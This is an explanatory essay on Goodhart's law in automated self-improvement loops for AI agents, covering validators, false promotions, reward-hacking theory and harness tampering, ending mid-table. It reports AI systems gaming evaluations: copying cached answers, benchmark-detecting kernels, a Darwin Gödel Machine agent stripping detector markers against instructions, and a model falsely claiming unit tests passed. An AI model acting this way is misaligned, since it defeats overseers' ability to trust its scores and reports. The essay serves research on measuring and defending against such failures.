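# Goodhart's law in automated self-improvement loops: changes that pass validation without improving capability

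## Proposers, validators and what counts as an improvement

An automated self-improvement loop is a program that changes an AI system, tests the changed version, and keeps the change if it passes. The proposer, usually a large language model, writes the changes. The validator determines which to keep, and may be a set of tasks with a scoring rule, a second language model acting as judge, or a formal criterion. Nobody has to approve each step, so a loop can try hundreds of changes in a single run.

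Such loops are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimises for it. The validator's test is a measure of capability, and the loop keeps only changes that do well on it. Over many rounds, the loop can collect changes that pass the test without making the system better at the work its builders care about.

### One turn of the loop

AutoResearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is among the simplest working loops. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, an agent edits a training script, runs it for a fixed time (say, five minutes on a GPU), and checks the validation loss, which is the model's error on data outside the training set. The agent commits the edit if the loss went down and rolls it back if the loss went up, then tries another edit.

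The incumbent is the version currently in force. The proposer studies where the incumbent fails and writes a change, and the incumbent with that one change applied is a candidate. The validator runs the candidate on the validation tasks and compares its score with the incumbent's. If the candidate meets the required threshold, the loop promotes it, making it the new incumbent. Otherwise, the loop discards the change. The next round starts from the current incumbent, so later changes build on every accepted change, good or bad.

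*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting patches without testing them. The loop finds this pattern in records of the agent's runs and, without changing the underlying model, drafts an instruction to run the tests before submitting. It then tries the instruction on separate coding tasks and keeps it if the results are good enough.

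Systems differ in how many experiments they run at once. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) runs one at a time, because parallel changes make it harder to tell which one caused a result. The system in *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) runs several candidates at once, all branched from the same incumbent, which stays fixed until every trial in the round has finished.

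### What the loop changes

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the weights of its model and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, turns the model into an agent. Self-improvement loops now exist for nearly every part of an agent.

Prompts are the easiest target for automated improvement. GEPA, a prompt optimiser, keeps a pool of candidate prompts instead of only the current best one. According to *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), in each iteration GEPA picks a parent prompt from the pool, runs it on a small batch of training tasks, and has a language model read the full record of those runs and write a revised prompt. To save money, GEPA scores the revision on the whole validation set only if it does better than its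 parent on the small batch.

A skill is a document of procedures and rules of thumb that an agent reads before it starts work. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trains a skill much as one would train a neural network. An optimiser model reads batches of successes and failures and proposes a limited number of additions, deletions and replacements. The loop keeps the edited document only if its validation score strictly rises. With GPT-5.5, the method raised the score on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, from 41.8 to 80.7. The finished skills contained only one to four accepted edits.

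Those figures come from tasks that were not used in the search. Yang and colleagues split their data into training tasks, which supply the experience, selection tasks, which are used to decide which edits to keep, and test tasks, which are used only for the final report. Many papers, including SkillOpt, call the selection tasks "held-out" because the proposer does not learn from them directly. In the stricter sense, held-out data is not used to propose or select changes, so only the test tasks qualify.

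*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) cites RSEA, a system that accepts a rewrite of an agent's memory only if success on separate tasks does not drop. This rule is softer than SkillOpt's because it allows ties. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model proposes edits to the code of the harness it runs in, while the model, evaluator and benchmark stay fixed. Pass rates rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, though the paper acknowledges that accepted edits may still reflect failure patterns specific to the benchmark.

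In *A-Train* (2026), an agent rewrites a model's training program so that training takes fewer resources. It uses local tests to choose which edits get a full training run on a hidden workload, and each accepted program becomes the starting point for the next round. Some loops also update the model's weights. Pu and colleagues describe MASS, which alternates between searching for better workflows and fine-tuning the model, and which ran for two cycles. The updated model then serves as executor, optimiser and evaluator, so the evaluator changes along with the system it evaluates.

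### From proof to experiment

A person did much of the validator's job in early self-modifying programs. According to Ren and colleagues, EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, depended heavily on its user to remove the unproductive ones. In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber and his collaborators automated this judgement with the success-story algorithm, which let a learner modify itself and periodically undid any modification that had not led to faster reward.

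Schmidhuber (2003) then set a much stricter standard in *Gödel Machines*, which describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite helps. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its initial software, what is known of its environment, and a utility function, typically expected reward over its remaining lifetime. The searcher generates proposed rewrites paired with proofs. It carries out a rewrite once it has proved that switching now yields higher utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search. Since continuing to search includes every better rewrite the machine might find later, the proof also shows that waiting would not yield higher utility.

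The machine can revise its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standard of the old one, so a proposer in this design cannot get a change accepted by loosening the test. Schmidhuber gives this rule as his answer to the worry that the machine might adopt a bogus utility function with enormous rewards.

The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, and in some environments it can never prove any. An agent built on a language model cannot meet the proof requirement, because nobody has axioms from which to derive whether a new search tool will improve or worsen its performance. Recent systems have returned to testing changes by experiment. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, built on the stated assumption that higher coding-benchmark scores indicate better coding ability. Benchmarks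 give builders a validator they can run but not the guarantee a proof would provide, because a benchmark result is evidence about the tasks in the benchmark, and any claim about other tasks is an inference.

### Scores, gains and false promotions

Stating that inference precisely takes a little notation, most of which comes from Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*. Let Q be the whole distribution of tasks one cares about, W a task drawn from it at random, and s(A, W) the score of system A on that task, between 0 and 1. The population score of A is its expected score over the distribution:

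V(A) = E[s(A, W)]

The true gain of a candidate B over the incumbent A is V(B) − V(A), which nobody can observe directly. The validator instead computes a selection score for each, which for A is the average of s(A, W) over n particular tasks. The measured gain is the candidate's selection score minus the incumbent's, and promotion depends on it. A false promotion is a promotion whose true gain is zero or negative.

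Shah and Kathrotia (2026) make the same distinction in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*. In their formulation, a harness optimiser should maximise expected success over the task distribution, subject to a token budget and a check against regressions, rather than the score on a small development set.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* credits AutoResearch's success to a signal that is "scalar and unambiguous", since the loss either fell or did not. That is true of the measured loss, but a fall in it does not establish that the population score improved. A loop that keeps only higher scores on a fixed set of tasks will show a rising curve whatever happens to V, because it discards every result that would have made the curve fall. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) sums the margins by which each kept edit beat its parent on the development set, and measures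 success on test tasks separately.

Sun and colleagues counted false promotions in live loops. A small language model proposed changes to a classifier for forest-cover data, with up to eight candidates a round for 200 rounds, and the validator reused the same 2,000 examples throughout. The experimenters kept another 50,000 examples out of the loops to estimate true gains. The simplest rule, which promotes the top scorer if it beats the incumbent, made 75 false promotions across 30 runs, or nearly one promotion in five. Despite these errors, the final systems were about 7 percentage points better than the starting point on the untouched examples, and the reused set overstated that gain by only about 0.4 points. This was a favourable case, though, because the labels left little room for cheating and 2,000 examples is a lot by the standards of agent benchmarks, where a single task may take an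 agent dozens of steps.

### Goodhart's law at the point of acceptance

A proposer succeeds when the validator accepts its change. Acceptance takes a higher selection score, and a better system is only one way to get it. The score also depends on which tasks happen to be in the set, so luck can raise it. It will rise for a rule that fits these tasks and no others, or for output that exploits a weakness in the grading script. It will rise if the agent finds the answers lying in its working directory. Behaviour that the test rewards although it does not solve the task better is an evaluation shortcut. In short:

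measured gain = true gain + the effect of everything else the score depends on

The validator measures only the sum of real improvement and score gains that don't reflect capability. Selecting for a large sum selects for both, and if real improvements are hard to find while empty gains are plentiful, the accepted changes will tend to be empty ones. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted such failures into four variants, several of which don't require a clever adversary. Even a proposer that made random edits would get some worthless ones accepted.

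Even V is a proxy for capability. It averages the score s, so a shortcut that exploited the grader on every task in Q would also raise V. The definitions identify real improvements only where s records whether the system actually solved the task, which a builder has to establish separately.

### An example with 250 tasks

In a hypothetical case, a team runs a loop on a coding agent. The validator uses the same 250 pass-or-fail tasks in every round. The proposer writes 4 candidates a round for 20 rounds, so 80 candidates are tested on those tasks. A typical candidate and the incumbent get different results on about 25 tasks, or 10%. On each of the other 225, both pass or both fail, so those tasks contribute nothing to the measured gain.

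Take a candidate with a true gain of exactly zero. On each task, the candidate's result minus the incumbent's is +1 with probability 0.05, −1 with probability 0.05, and 0 otherwise. That difference has mean 0 and variance 0.1. Averaged over 250 independent tasks, its variance is 0.1/250 = 0.0004, and the standard deviation is the square root of that:

√(0.1/250) = 0.02

The measured gain of a worthless change therefore has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, or 5 tasks. Treating the 25 disagreements as fair coin tosses gives the same result, because the difference between the number of heads and tails in 25 tosses has a standard deviation of 5. The standard deviation is almost the same for a candidate with a true gain of a few points.

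Two points is large compared with the usual gain from a single edit. Under a rule that accepts any strictly higher score, a worthless candidate gets through about 46% of the time. It ties about 8% of the time, so a rule that also accepts ties would let it through more than half the time. Nearly one worthless candidate in five shows a gain of 2 points or more. The strict rule also wrongly rejects a candidate with a true gain of 1 point about a third of the time.

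The comparison would be even noisier without pairing. If the team tested the candidate and incumbent on two separate sets of 250 tasks, and both passed about half, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores would be about 4.5 points. Adding tasks reduces the noise slowly. Even with pairing, cutting it from 2 points to half a point takes 16 times as many tasks, or 4,000, and every candidate has to run on all of them. Repeated evaluation is already expensive at ordinary sizes, and the loop in *Capability-Driven Self-Evolution of Agent Memory* (2026) saves money by reusing stored outputs from any component that an edit leaves unchanged.

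Some of the 10% disagreement may not come from the edit. An agent built on a language model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next with no change to its code, so even an incumbent tested against itself would show some wins and losses.

The 2-point figure also rests on the assumptions that the 250 tasks are a random sample from Q and that the candidate has not been fitted to them. Both can hold in the first round. From the second round on, the incumbent may have been selected using these same tasks, and a proposer that receives scores or logs from them can tailor its next changes to them.

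## Why accepted changes drift away from capability

The luck in the 250-task example is a case of regressional Goodhart, one of four variants described in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The other three are extremal, causal and adversarial, and all four can occur in a self-improvement loop.

### The four variants in a loop

Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect measure. If the metric equals the goal plus random noise, the highest-scoring option probably has both a good true value and a lucky error, so its true value tends to fall short of its score. A self-improvement loop therefore promotes a candidate partly for its capability and partly for the luck in its score. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

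Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches systems for which the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. AutoResearch judges a training script by its loss after about five minutes. Ordinary scripts with a low loss at five minutes probably also have a low loss after a week. Hundreds of rounds of optimizing the five-minute loss may lead to scripts for which this is no longer true, such as one that lowers the learning rate so fast that the model soon stops improving. The loss is accurate and nobody has cheated, but the builder is relying on a relationship learned from a different kind of script.

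In causal Goodhart, an intervention raises the score without improving the capability that normally produces high scores. In the simplest case, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, someone sets the metric directly, like a teacher who alters grades. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the program-evolving system AlphaEvolve, describes one user's run that defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Such hacks remained common even though a critique agent looked for loopholes before each search began.

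Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with a different goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras because the British authorities paid for dead ones. A loop that rewards its proposer for accepted changes creates the same incentive. The proposer doesn't need to intend deception, because training on acceptance makes it produce more of whatever gets accepted.

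### What a measured gain is worth

The size of the regressional effect depends on how much candidates really differ and how noisy the validator is. Suppose the true gains of candidates follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 point, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the example. Measured gains then have variance 1 + 4 = 5, of which real differences contribute one fifth. For a candidate with measured gain m, the expected true gain is

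E[true gain | m] = m × 1² / (1² + 2²) = m/5

Candidates that measure 5 points better than the incumbent are actually 1 point better on average. Their true gains vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so roughly 13% of them are no better than the incumbent. Among candidates that measure 2 points better, about a third are no better.

This calculation assumes that the average proposed change is harmless, which is optimistic for an already-tuned system. If the average change lowers true performance by 1 point, the expected true gain becomes −1 + (m + 1)/5, so a candidate needs a measured gain of 4 points for its expected true gain to reach zero.

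The more candidates the loop chooses from, the more luck inflates the top score. Suppose all 80 candidates in the example are as good as the incumbent, and the loop measures each against it. The largest of 80 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.43, so the top scorer looks almost 5 points better by luck alone. If the candidates do differ, with the 1-point spread assumed above, the top scorer has a measured gain of about 5.4 points but a true gain of about 1.1. The best candidate in the pool has a true gain of about 2.4 points, but the loop usually picks a different one. With four times as many tasks, the noise would fall to 1 point and the top scorer's expected true gain would rise to 1.7.

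### Rare shortcuts among ordinary candidates

Now suppose that 2% of candidates carry an evaluation shortcut that adds 10 points to the measured gain and nothing to the true gain. In every other respect they resemble the rest. Measured gains then centre on 0 for ordinary candidates and on 10 for those with the shortcut, with variance 5 in both groups. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of a shortcut by the ratio of the two densities at m:

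odds of a shortcut = (0.02/0.98) × exp(−(m − 10)²/10) / exp(−m²/10) = (0.02/0.98) × exp(2m − 10)

At +5 the two densities are equal, so the probability of a shortcut stays at 2%. Each point above +5 multiplies the odds of a shortcut by about 7.4.

| Measured gain | Probability of a shortcut | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | under 0.01% | +0.4 |
| +5 | 2% | +1.0 |
| +7 | 53% | +0.3 |
| +8 | 89% | −0.2 |
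| +10 | 99.8% | 0.0 |

The expected true gain rises with the score up to about +5.5, then falls. At +8 it is slightly negative, because a candidate that scores only +8 with a 10-point shortcut probably got worse elsewhere.

Requiring a larger gain raises the share of accepted candidates that carry the shortcut, from about 4% when the validator accepts any gain above zero to about 61% when it requires more than 5 points. A candidate with a real gain of 1 point and no shortcut passes the 5-point threshold about 2% of the time, while one with the shortcut and no real gain passes 99% of the time. Using more tasks would reduce validation noise and preserve some of the small real gains, but it wouldn't filter out a shortcut that works on every task.

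The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on shortcuts raising the score more than real improvements do. Early in a project, when the agent has an obvious bug, a real gain of 10 points may be quite likely, but the example looks realistic for more mature systems. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit that traced most of the largest reported gains to shortcuts. It argues that loops accumulate only changes whose effect exceeds the noise, whether or not the effect is genuine.

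### Selection, adaptation and training

The calculations so far treat the proposer as a source of random candidates. Selection alone can cause drift even then, and Zeng and colleagues measured how large it can be. They studied eight runs each of GEPA and a variant of SkillOpt on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with the language model's weights frozen. The agents gained 6.9 to 9.0 points by the loops' own scores. The researchers then reran every intermediate version on the same validation tasks, eight times per task instead of once, and found that the gains ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points.

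Because the versions were rerun on the same tasks, one that had memorised those tasks or exploited their grader would have kept its advantage. The advantage disappeared, so it must have come mostly from lucky runs. Lucky runs would have inflated the scores even if the proposers in these methods had not read records of earlier attempts.

A proposer that reads scores and logs can also tailor its changes to the test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that adapted to the phrasing its judge, a language model, rewarded. The score rose, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. In other runs, which had no sandbox, the agents under test listed a directory, found cached results from earlier evaluations, and copied the expected answers. Neither case required changing a model's weights. Pu and colleagues cite a similar divergence in coding, where reviews written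 by a model grew more favourable while the quality of the code declined. The adaptation can be quite specific to the test, as with GPU kernels that run fast only when they detect the benchmark.

Adaptation doesn't always lead to more cheating, though. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested a line of agents that a loop had selected by a numeric grade, using kernel-engineering tasks that the grade did not cover. The first agent hacked its reward in 55% of cases, a later one in 39%, and a still later one in 32%. An agent designed by people did so in 39%. The test had only 38 cases, so the last agent and the human-designed one differed by about three cases. The fall from 55% to 32% is stronger evidence of a real change, but the experiment does not identify which rewrites caused it.

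Some builders also train the proposer's weights on results. Evo², described by Pu and colleagues, has a model propose edits to an agent's harness and trains that model on the evaluated outcomes of the edits. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives the closest theoretical account of what can go wrong. It studies a language model that receives a reward of 1 whenever an automatic checker accepts its answer. The same analysis applies to a proposer, with the proposed change in place of the answer and the validator in place of the checker.

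Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). Training raises p and is indifferent to q. Correctness therefore falls whenever

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

that is, when the spread of errors among accepted answers costs more than the rise in acceptance brings in.

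Moya and colleagues attribute the growth of q to two effects. The first, which they call hack bias, arises because accepted errors contribute to each weight update in proportion to their share. Training therefore reinforces them more strongly as they become more common, which can make them more common still. The second, leakage, depends on how answers are related inside the model. Updates that favour correct answers over rejected ones may also favour accepted errors over correct answers, or they may do the opposite, which can cancel the bias. Growth in q is therefore not inevitable. In simulations where errors initially made up 10% of accepted answers, correctness improved throughout. When they initially made up 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the start.

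Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After 20 rounds, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Copying the hint was an unusually easy shortcut to find, because the prompts supplied it and the model had already seen examples of it in earlier training. The result therefore doesn't show how often such a large gap would occur. When the experimenters audited a quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and adjusted the training accordingly, the model got 95.2% right.

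Large training runs can keep detected cases of such behaviour rare. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two language models trained by reinforcement learning, describes repeated clean-up of hackable environments, regular audits, and a grader that gave confirmed hacks zero reward. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout. A trained system can also drift without cheating. Pu and colleagues cite a case in which optimisation settled on simpler research ideas, which raised the average reward but not the best result.

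### How an early false promotion compounds

The loop builds later candidates on the incumbent, so a false promotion affects every round after it. Suppose the incumbent has acquired the 10-point shortcut. Its successors inherit the shortcut, and because both sides of each comparison now have it, later measured gains look normal. An edit that removed the shortcut would score 10 points lower, or five standard deviations of noise, so the validator would reject it.

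A loop that stores a lucky score and compares later candidates with it can reject real improvements, which is a milder form of damage. Suppose the incumbent was accepted with a measured gain of 5 points, of which 4 were luck. A new candidate that is really 1 point better than the incumbent will, on average, score 3 points below the stored score. Rerunning the incumbent in each round removes the luck from run-to-run variation, but not the luck from a favourable set of tasks.

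Harmful promotions also add up. Zeng and colleagues started all runs of a method from the same version, and by the final round the true quality of the resulting versions had a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 5 points, depending on the method and the model. They compare the process to an unguided random walk. If each promotion moved true quality by about 1 point in a random direction, 16 promotions would produce a standard deviation of about 4 points.

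Keeping a pool of candidates instead of a single incumbent only partly solves the problem. According to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), one hacked solution with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the whole population. The paper's system, Vesper, has a separate agent read the code of each candidate that passes evaluation, and bars suspected hacks from becoming parents.

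Fixing a flawed benchmark may not undo the damage it caused. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own improvement procedure. Roesner and Kohno poisoned the benchmark with tasks that used self-signed security certificates, and the rewriting agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks outside the benchmark. This continued even after further evolution on a clean benchmark, which did not reward removing the instruction.

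### Whether any proxy is safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved that finding a validator whose score never rises while capability falls is much harder than it sounds. Their proof concerns policies, which are rules giving the probability of each action in each situation. Each version of the system in a loop corresponds to a policy. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise.

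Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 point for each clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it may score two outcomes equally when one is better, but it never scores the worse one higher. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning both of the other rooms.

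That robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but policies can also vary continuously. Skalse and colleagues' main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set (roughly, a policy together with all the slightly different policies around it). On such a set, a proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward is always hackable, unless one of the two reward functions is constant, and a constant proxy is useless for choosing between policies.

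In the proof, each policy is a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so each reward function has a single direction in which it rises fastest. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other, and an open set has room for that step. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't rule this out, because that set also contains an open set.

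The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the points representing the policies must not all lie on one line.

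The impossibility result doesn't strictly apply to a loop that tests 80 edited prompts, because the set of prompts is finite. A safe proxy exists in that case, but the proof constructs it by modifying the true reward, so it doesn't help a builder who needs a proxy because the true reward is unavailable. Training a proposer's weights in small steps is closer to the continuous setting of the main theorem.

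The definition is also very strict. One reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would reach either policy, and Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) discusses a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that scores best on it is worse than the reference policy by the true reward. A similar test for a loop would be whether its final system is at least as good as its first. The loops that Sun and colleagues studied pass this test easily, despite their many false promotions.

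### Better proxies and earlier stopping

Under the looser definition, a builder might get around the theorem in practice by using a proxy that is good enough, or by stopping before the harm begins. Most of the evidence on this comes from reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy models on its preferences, and optimised a language model against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score kept rising.

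*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve from that earlier work as

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in gold reward and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the original's. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The whole gain is gone at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. The 2024 paper found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model, so removing the explicit proxy did not remove the problem.

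In the original experiments, improving the proxy through larger reward models and more data made the decline less steep. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback also slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). But *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that more capable agents often reached higher proxy reward and lower true reward than weaker ones.

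The price of a better proxy is now clearer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how the achievable gain depends on both the number of preference comparisons, M, and the permitted divergence, K. It grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation has no more information to use and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The paper compares the problem to choosing among random draws from a normal distribution using noisy comparisons, which is also what a loop does when it picks the best of 80 candidates.

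*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why stopping optimisation early can help. When proxy rewards were optimised in small artificial environments such as grid worlds, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 trials. The explanation builds on the geometry that Skalse and colleagues used, in which the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Optimisation first moves through the interior in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the proxy and true reward directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

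They used this to derive a rule that stops optimisation when the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour drops below a threshold, which depends on the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule prevented a decline in every trial. However, it stops as soon as any true reward within that angle could start to fall, so on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the attainable reward, depending on the environment.

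The rule is hard to apply to a self-improvement loop because it requires a bound on how wrong the validator can be, and the loop's own records cannot provide one. Moya and colleagues proved that if the checker's verdicts are the only feedback, the complete training record has the same statistical distribution whether some accepted answers are wrong or none are. By the same reasoning, a loop's history of scores and promotions does not show where true capability peaked, so locating the peak requires evidence from outside the validator. Stopping early also does little against a shortcut that turns up by chance. With four candidates a round and a 2% chance of a shortcut in each candidate, a shortcut is more likely than not to have appeared by the ninth round.

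## Deciding what the proposer may change

Some shortcuts exploit a weak test without changing it, while others require the proposer to edit something the score depends on, such as a log, a scoring script or a results file. A builder can prevent many of the second kind by deciding before the first round which files, tools and records the proposer may edit. However, every restriction also blocks some real improvements.

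### Following a score from task to promotion

The coding agent's selection score comes from 250 validation tasks. Each task's files contain a problem, a code repository and the tests that a correct solution must pass. The loop runs the candidate on each task, and the candidate writes a patch and a log of what it did. A scoring script extracts the patch, runs the tests and records a pass or a fail. Another script averages the 250 results and saves the selection score, which the promotion rule uses to compare the candidate with the incumbent. The loop then gives the scores, the logs and the agent's own notes to the proposer for the next round.

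The builder should mark each of these links that the proposer can change. Indirect access counts, because a candidate runs code that the proposer wrote. If the candidate has permission to write to the results directory, the proposer effectively does too, even without a tool for editing that directory. *BenchShield* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring agent benchmarks, includes every component on the path to the score in the evaluation boundary.

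In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents could change their prompts, tools, memory, logging, output parsing and control flow, including the procedure for proposing later changes. The evaluator, the task data, the underlying language model and the number of iterations stayed fixed. So did the rule for choosing which agents to build on, except in one side experiment.

Logging and output parsing are hard to classify because they belong to the agent, but a scorer may depend on them. One of the Hyperagents tasks was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The first agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, and the best later agents reached a median of 0.71. One recorded agent accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so correct formatting with almost no judgement could score about 0.5. Much of the rise therefore probably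 came from learning the answer format. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) recommends keeping the answer format outside what the proposer can edit, so that measured gains reflect better performance on the task itself.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) lets its proposer make a wide range of changes. It starts with one simple coding agent that has a tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each iteration, a parent agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own Python code. The agent's language model stays the same.

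The DGM keeps an archive of agents instead of a single incumbent. Every agent that runs and can still edit code is added, and any agent in the archive can become a parent later. Those with high scores and few offspring are the most likely to be chosen. This lets the search pass through weaker versions, and the best agent's ancestry included two dips in performance.

Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub, rose from 20% to 50%. The agents had gained finer editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best one. Zhang and colleagues tested the most promising agents on 200 tasks, where a score of 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so luck alone can't explain the rise. Some of the gain may still be specific to the tasks that guided the search. On Polyglot, a second coding benchmark, the best agent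 improved by 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search but by only 16.5 points on the full benchmark. The improvements carried over in part to other models and benchmarks.

The agents could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. It is less clear whether they could edit any part of the evaluation. The main text limits self-modification to the agent's own code, but the ethics statement also mentions "evaluation harnesses" without specifying which parts. A file-by-file list like the one in *Hyperagents* would have made this clear.

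### A perfect score from removed markers

The DGM paper also describes an experiment in which the agent could not see the scorer but could edit the code that produced the scorer's evidence. When its input grew very long, the agent's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one log it reported that six unit tests had passed, although it had run none. Zhang and colleagues gave the DGM the goal of eliminating these false claims, ran it for 150 iterations, and tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks.

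To detect false claims, they had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. A model that imitated a tool call would imitate the markers too, so markers in the model's own text were evidence of a false claim. For each task, an agent could earn up to 1 point for making no false claims and, if it made none, up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

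Agent 96 reached its score of 1.67 legitimately. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool result from the text if the tool had not run. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. One of them switched the log to a new format without the markers the detector relied on, despite instructions not to change them. The underlying problem remained, but the detector could no longer find it.

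Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they saw more cheating of this kind when they left the functions visible. But hiding the functions couldn't protect markers that the agent's own code produced. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the researchers caught the removals because the archive keeps a traceable record of every code change.

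Locking the logging code would have stopped agent 114, but it would also have blocked the first steps towards agent 96. A better solution would be to run the tools in a separate process that keeps its own record of every call. The scorer could compare the agent's claims with that record, and the agent could reorganise its own log freely.

Without someone reading the changes, a false score like this can take over the search. *Hyperagents* uses a rule for choosing parents similar to the DGM's and gives it in full. An agent with score α and n working children has the weight

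w = 1/(1 + n) × 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − m)))

where m is the average of the three highest scores in the archive. Suppose several agents score 0.5, none has children, and a new agent gets a false score of 1.0. Then m is 0.67, and the loop is about six times as likely to choose the new agent as any one of the others. If two of its children inherit the false score, m rises to 1. Each of those children then outweighs an honest agent by about 75 to 1.

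### An audit of published runs

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, searched for similar edits in the published runs of five systems. They classify each case of harness tampering by the role of the affected code and by the obligation that the edit violates. There are five roles:

- Execution code loads and runs a candidate.
- Evaluation code turns the candidate's output into scores or judgements.
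- Selection code decides which candidates to keep.
- Recording code stores versions, results and decisions.
- Propagation code supplies memory or earlier versions to later rounds.

The seven obligations are conditions that should hold wherever they apply.

| Obligation | Condition |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion that the loop draws from it |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event or value it represents |
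| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows its required procedure |
| Authorization and access boundaries | An action stays within its permissions |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | A protected file or state keeps its proper contents |
| Provenance and source attribution | A result carries the right version, run and source |
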